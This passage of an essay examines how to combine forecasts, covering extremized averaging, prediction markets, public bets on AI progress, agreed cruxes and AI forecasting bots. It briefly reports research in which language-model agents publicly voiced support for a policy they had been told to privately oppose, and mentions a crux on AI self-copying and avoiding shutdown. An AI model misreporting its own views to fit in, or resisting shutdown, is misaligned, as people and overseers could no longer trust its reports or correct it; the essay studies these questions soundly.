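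Discussion clearly helped, which counts against the idea that it mostly spreads conformity. But these teams had unusual advantages. Members submitted their own forecasts and didn't need to agree, the project taught them to ask for evidence and criticize constructively, and nobody's job depended on a teammate's opinion. The table also averages individual scores, which could hide a decline in the accuracy of the group's average forecast. On Estimize, that average got worse even as individual forecasts improved. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since Tetlock and colleagues credit teamwork or markets with a gain of about 10% over people working alone.

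Teams could still be wrong together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20%, the rate at which such events happened, and lowered their estimates over the following months. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone, scoring 1.44 against 1.31 (lower is better), roughly the scores for forecasting 15% and 19% throughout. A single outcome can't show that 15% was a bad forecast.

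The project gained even more from how it combined forecasts. Suppose three researchers start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that makes her 70% sure of yes. Their average is 70%, but a person who had seen all three pieces of evidence would be 93% sure. Each researcher sensibly hedges because she might be missing something, and the average preserves the hedging even though the others have some of what she is missing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone who should say 95% can be 5 points too high at most, but can be 95 points too low. They correct both problems by replacing the average p with

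p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a value of a above 1 pushes the average away from 50%. When a is 3, 70% becomes 93%.

On 80 yes-or-no questions, the best value of a improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148 for people who rated themselves more expert on the question, and from 0.196 to 0.139 for the rest. Baron and colleagues chose that value using the same questions, which somewhat overstates the gain. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from this kind of algorithm at 35% over plain averaging, compared with about 10% from training.

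The correction assumes that people have different evidence. If the three researchers had all read the same report, 70% would have been the right answer and 93% would have been badly overconfident. The correction can also erase the influence of a dissenting forecast, as in the group where four people say 10% and a fifth says 80%.

| How hard the formula pushes | Equal weights | Dissenter has 16 times the weight of each of the others |
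|---|---|---|
| No push | 24% | 66% |
| a = 1.5 | 15% | 73% |
| a = 2.5 | 5% | 84% |

With equal weights and a strong push, the group's forecast is lower than every member's forecast. The right-hand column is realistic for a dissenter with an outstanding record. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), in the tournament's last season the project's algorithm used an a of 1.5 and gave the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of a middling one.

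Atanasov and colleagues also found that small groups of superforecasters were 21% more accurate than crowds three times their size. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts still beat the full algorithm applied to the larger crowd by 15%. The project could identify superforecasters because half of its questions closed within 82 days. Forecasters can't build a record that way on questions about 2050, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A record in another subject is an imperfect substitute, as the superforecasters' results on AI in the persuasion tournament showed.

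### Paying a correct minority

Prediction markets let a dissenter bet on her view without a track record. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 60% expects to double her money by buying at that price. The further the price is from her estimate, the more she expects to make, whereas social penalties usually increase with distance from the consensus.

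A dissenting trader can also move the price. The Good Judgment Project gave each trader $10,000 in play money, and in some of its markets a computer program was always available to trade and raised a contract's price as people bought it. By the program's formula, a trader who spent all her money on an event priced at 10% would raise the price to about 40%, whereas a lone dissenter in a large survey hardly moves the mean. If the event happened, she would have about $44,000. A rich trader with poor judgment could move the price just as far, but he would lose his money and have less influence next time.

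In 2017, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reported an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, either in markets or by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But teams stating probabilities beat the markets when their average gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and was adjusted to correct for overly cautious forecasts. The teams' advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

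That is a bad sign for markets on distant AI questions. A market also needs enough trading for prices to respond to evidence. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary markets, where every buyer needs a seller, were less accurate than the program-run markets, especially when few people traded.

A market on a distant event also ties up money. Suppose a contract on human-level AI by 2040 costs 40 cents. A trader who believes the probability is 50% expects a profit of 25%, but over fourteen years that is only 1.6% a year. If she could earn 4% a year on bonds, she should buy the contract only below 29 cents. She should bet against it only when the price is above 71 cents, so that this bet also costs less than 29 cents. Between those prices she has no reason to trade, so the market price could stay 20 points away from what she and everyone like her believes. Markets that pay interest on the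 money staked reduce this problem. Interest doesn't solve it for someone who expects human-level AI to make everyone either rich or dead, since she would have little use for the winnings.

Traders also have to agree on what counts as "AGI". Sarma and colleagues note that in one survey of researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A market's date for AGI could therefore be right under one definition and 69 years off under another. Even for nearer questions, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction sites cover few subjects and manipulate the rules for settling questions.

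### Public bets

Two people who disagree can also bet directly with each other on terms they write themselves. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

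The bet has a year left. AI looks likely to pass the test on proofs, which was also part of the bet Marcus offered Elon Musk. But if the judges decide that no AI has written a prize-worthy book or screenplay, Brundage will need AI to pass all eight other tests to win.

Somebody who cared only about the money would need to be 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side, so Brundage was staking a lot on a bold forecast. Marcus's side is attractive to anyone who thinks AI has less than a 91% chance, including many people who expect fast progress, so taking it reveals little about what he believes. To learn that, a forecaster would need to know the worst odds he would accept.

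Other bets on AI have used different terms.

| Bettors | Question | Stakes | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | Will a computer pass a demanding Turing test by 2029? | $10,000 each, for charity | Open |
| Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017 | Will AI end the world before 2030? | Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 plus inflation if the world survives | Open |
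| Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor, 2022 | Will image generators follow several complicated descriptions by June 2025? | $100 | Alexander won |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Will AI do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027? | $2,000 against $20,000, for charity | Open |

Caplan and Yudkowsky had the optimist pay first in their bet on the end of the world, because the pessimist could not collect if he won. Alexander's bet shows how hard it is to write clear terms. Three months after making it, he announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim after readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions. Image generators later met the terms before the deadline.

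These sums are all small for the people involved, and most of the winnings go to charity. The bettors risk mainly their reputations, as they would by publishing a dated forecast, but a bet also gives each of them an opponent who will remember the date. Betting doesn't help a junior researcher for whom making the forecast in public is too risky.

### Agreeing in advance on what would change minds

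A bet settles who was right about one event, but the loser can still decide that the event didn't matter. Tetlock and colleagues proposed that rival camps make "reputational bets", in which they state beforehand how far a result would change their confidence. This is a form of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that people in polarized debates would make more careful claims if they expected to be tested soon.

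The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its 22 participants from the two camps on AI risk, whose estimates were 20% and 0.12%. According to its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the camps worked together to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

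A crux can bring two camps together only if they disagree about the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worried camp's forecast would rise from 20% to 24% if the evaluator found this and fall to 14% if it didn't. The worried camp thinks the finding is 60% likely, so it expects its forecast to stay at 20% on average. Sceptics who think the finding is only 10% likely expect the worried camp's forecast to fall to 15% on average. The worried camp likewise expects the evidence to move the sceptics.

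The institute expected even one of the strongest cruxes to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap, and neither camp moved much toward the other during the project. The camps were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm (extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery) within the next thousand years, giving medians of 30% and 40%.

Fear of ridicule does not explain this disagreement well, because both camps had stated their estimates to people who rejected them. The institute concluded that the camps differed mainly in their long-run expectations and their basic views of how the world changes, not because they had failed to listen or disagreed about the next few years. If so, results up to 2030 will do little to show who is right, however carefully the camps word their questions.

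An organisation without real dissenters might appoint a devil's advocate, who faces no penalty for arguing against the majority because the role was assigned. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in experiments published in 2001. Small groups came up with more and better solutions when one member sincerely argued against the majority than when one did so as a devil's advocate. It made no difference whether the others knew the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, and hearing an advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

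Nemeth's earlier work found that a sincere minority can stimulate original thinking even when it is wrong. People seem to look harder at a question when a colleague persists with an unpopular answer despite being penalized for it. Assigning someone the role of dissenter removes the penalty, and may therefore remove part of the benefit. But Nemeth measured the ideas people produced, not the accuracy of their forecasts, and a devil's advocate who brings new evidence could still improve a forecast. On a panel about AI, appointing a member to argue for human-level AI by 2028 would probably be less useful than inviting somebody who believes it will arrive by then.

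### Forecasters with no career to protect

AI forecasters have no jobs to lose, and they have become very accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that result on the institute's own test. On Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026, the difference was only 0.26 points, well within the range of chance, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

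But the bots made the same mistake about AI as people did. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026. This weakens the theory that people underestimated AI progress because they feared looking foolish, since a program with nothing to fear gave much the same answer. It doesn't rule the theory out, because AI models learn from human writing and could have absorbed a caution that began as people's fear.

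AI forecasters may also rely on other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices, and cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the worry is reasonable. A bot can score as well as the market by copying its prices, but this adds no evidence. If traders then consult the bot, they may mistake its agreement for confirmation, much as later speakers in a cascade do.

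A second or third AI model may not add much evidence either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + 2r)/3, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces squared error by only 15%, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by 23%. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three would reduce it by more than half.

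Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people, but that comparison is shaky because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. Two people who independently forecast 10% for the same events, one in ten of which happens, will have perfectly correlated errors because the same events surprise them both. A fair comparison would measure individual people's errors on the same 568 questions. The models were also older and less accurate than today's. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, against 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd.

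The study also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' later forecasts, but mostly because both moved toward the truth. The remaining effect was small and could have been chance. The test had only a 23% probability of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that the errors had not spread.

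In Wilson's results, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots, pooled regardless of their records, scored 12.08 points per question worse than the professionals did. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the ten best. If many bots use the same few models, adding another mostly gives more weight to the forecast the group already makes, and less to a better bot whose forecast differs. The Good Judgment Project's small groups of superforecasters beat larger crowds for a similar reason. Picking the ten best bots works only for questions that resolve quickly enough to show which bots those are.

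Letting bots discuss their forecasts could make matters worse. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* simulated discussions of a policy that most agents privately opposed. Depending on which of eight models ran the agents, 64% to 94% of the opponents voiced support for the policy or made neutral remarks. They had been told that others seemed to support it and that they should try to fit in. Without either instruction, 52% to 92% still did the same, so agents can conform even when they have no job to lose.

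One agent then said openly that it had serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. This produced a large rise in open opposition in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, and never with Kimi-K2.7. With GPT-4o, telling the group about an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy succeeded in only 25% of scenarios, while a vaguer remark that several people privately shared the concern succeeded in 64%. If people reacted the same way, publishing an anonymous survey would do less to bring out hidden views than its organisers hope, but language models may respond oddly to statistics.

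The researchers assigned these agents their opinions, so the agents were closer to Nemeth's devil's advocates than to her sincere dissenters. They also received no reward for accuracy. An AI forecaster that answers alone and receives a Brier score has more reason to keep its own estimate, and the Metaculus bots compete on their scores. But companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, and a team that discusses a question before forecasting could report a consensus that most of its members had not reached on their own.
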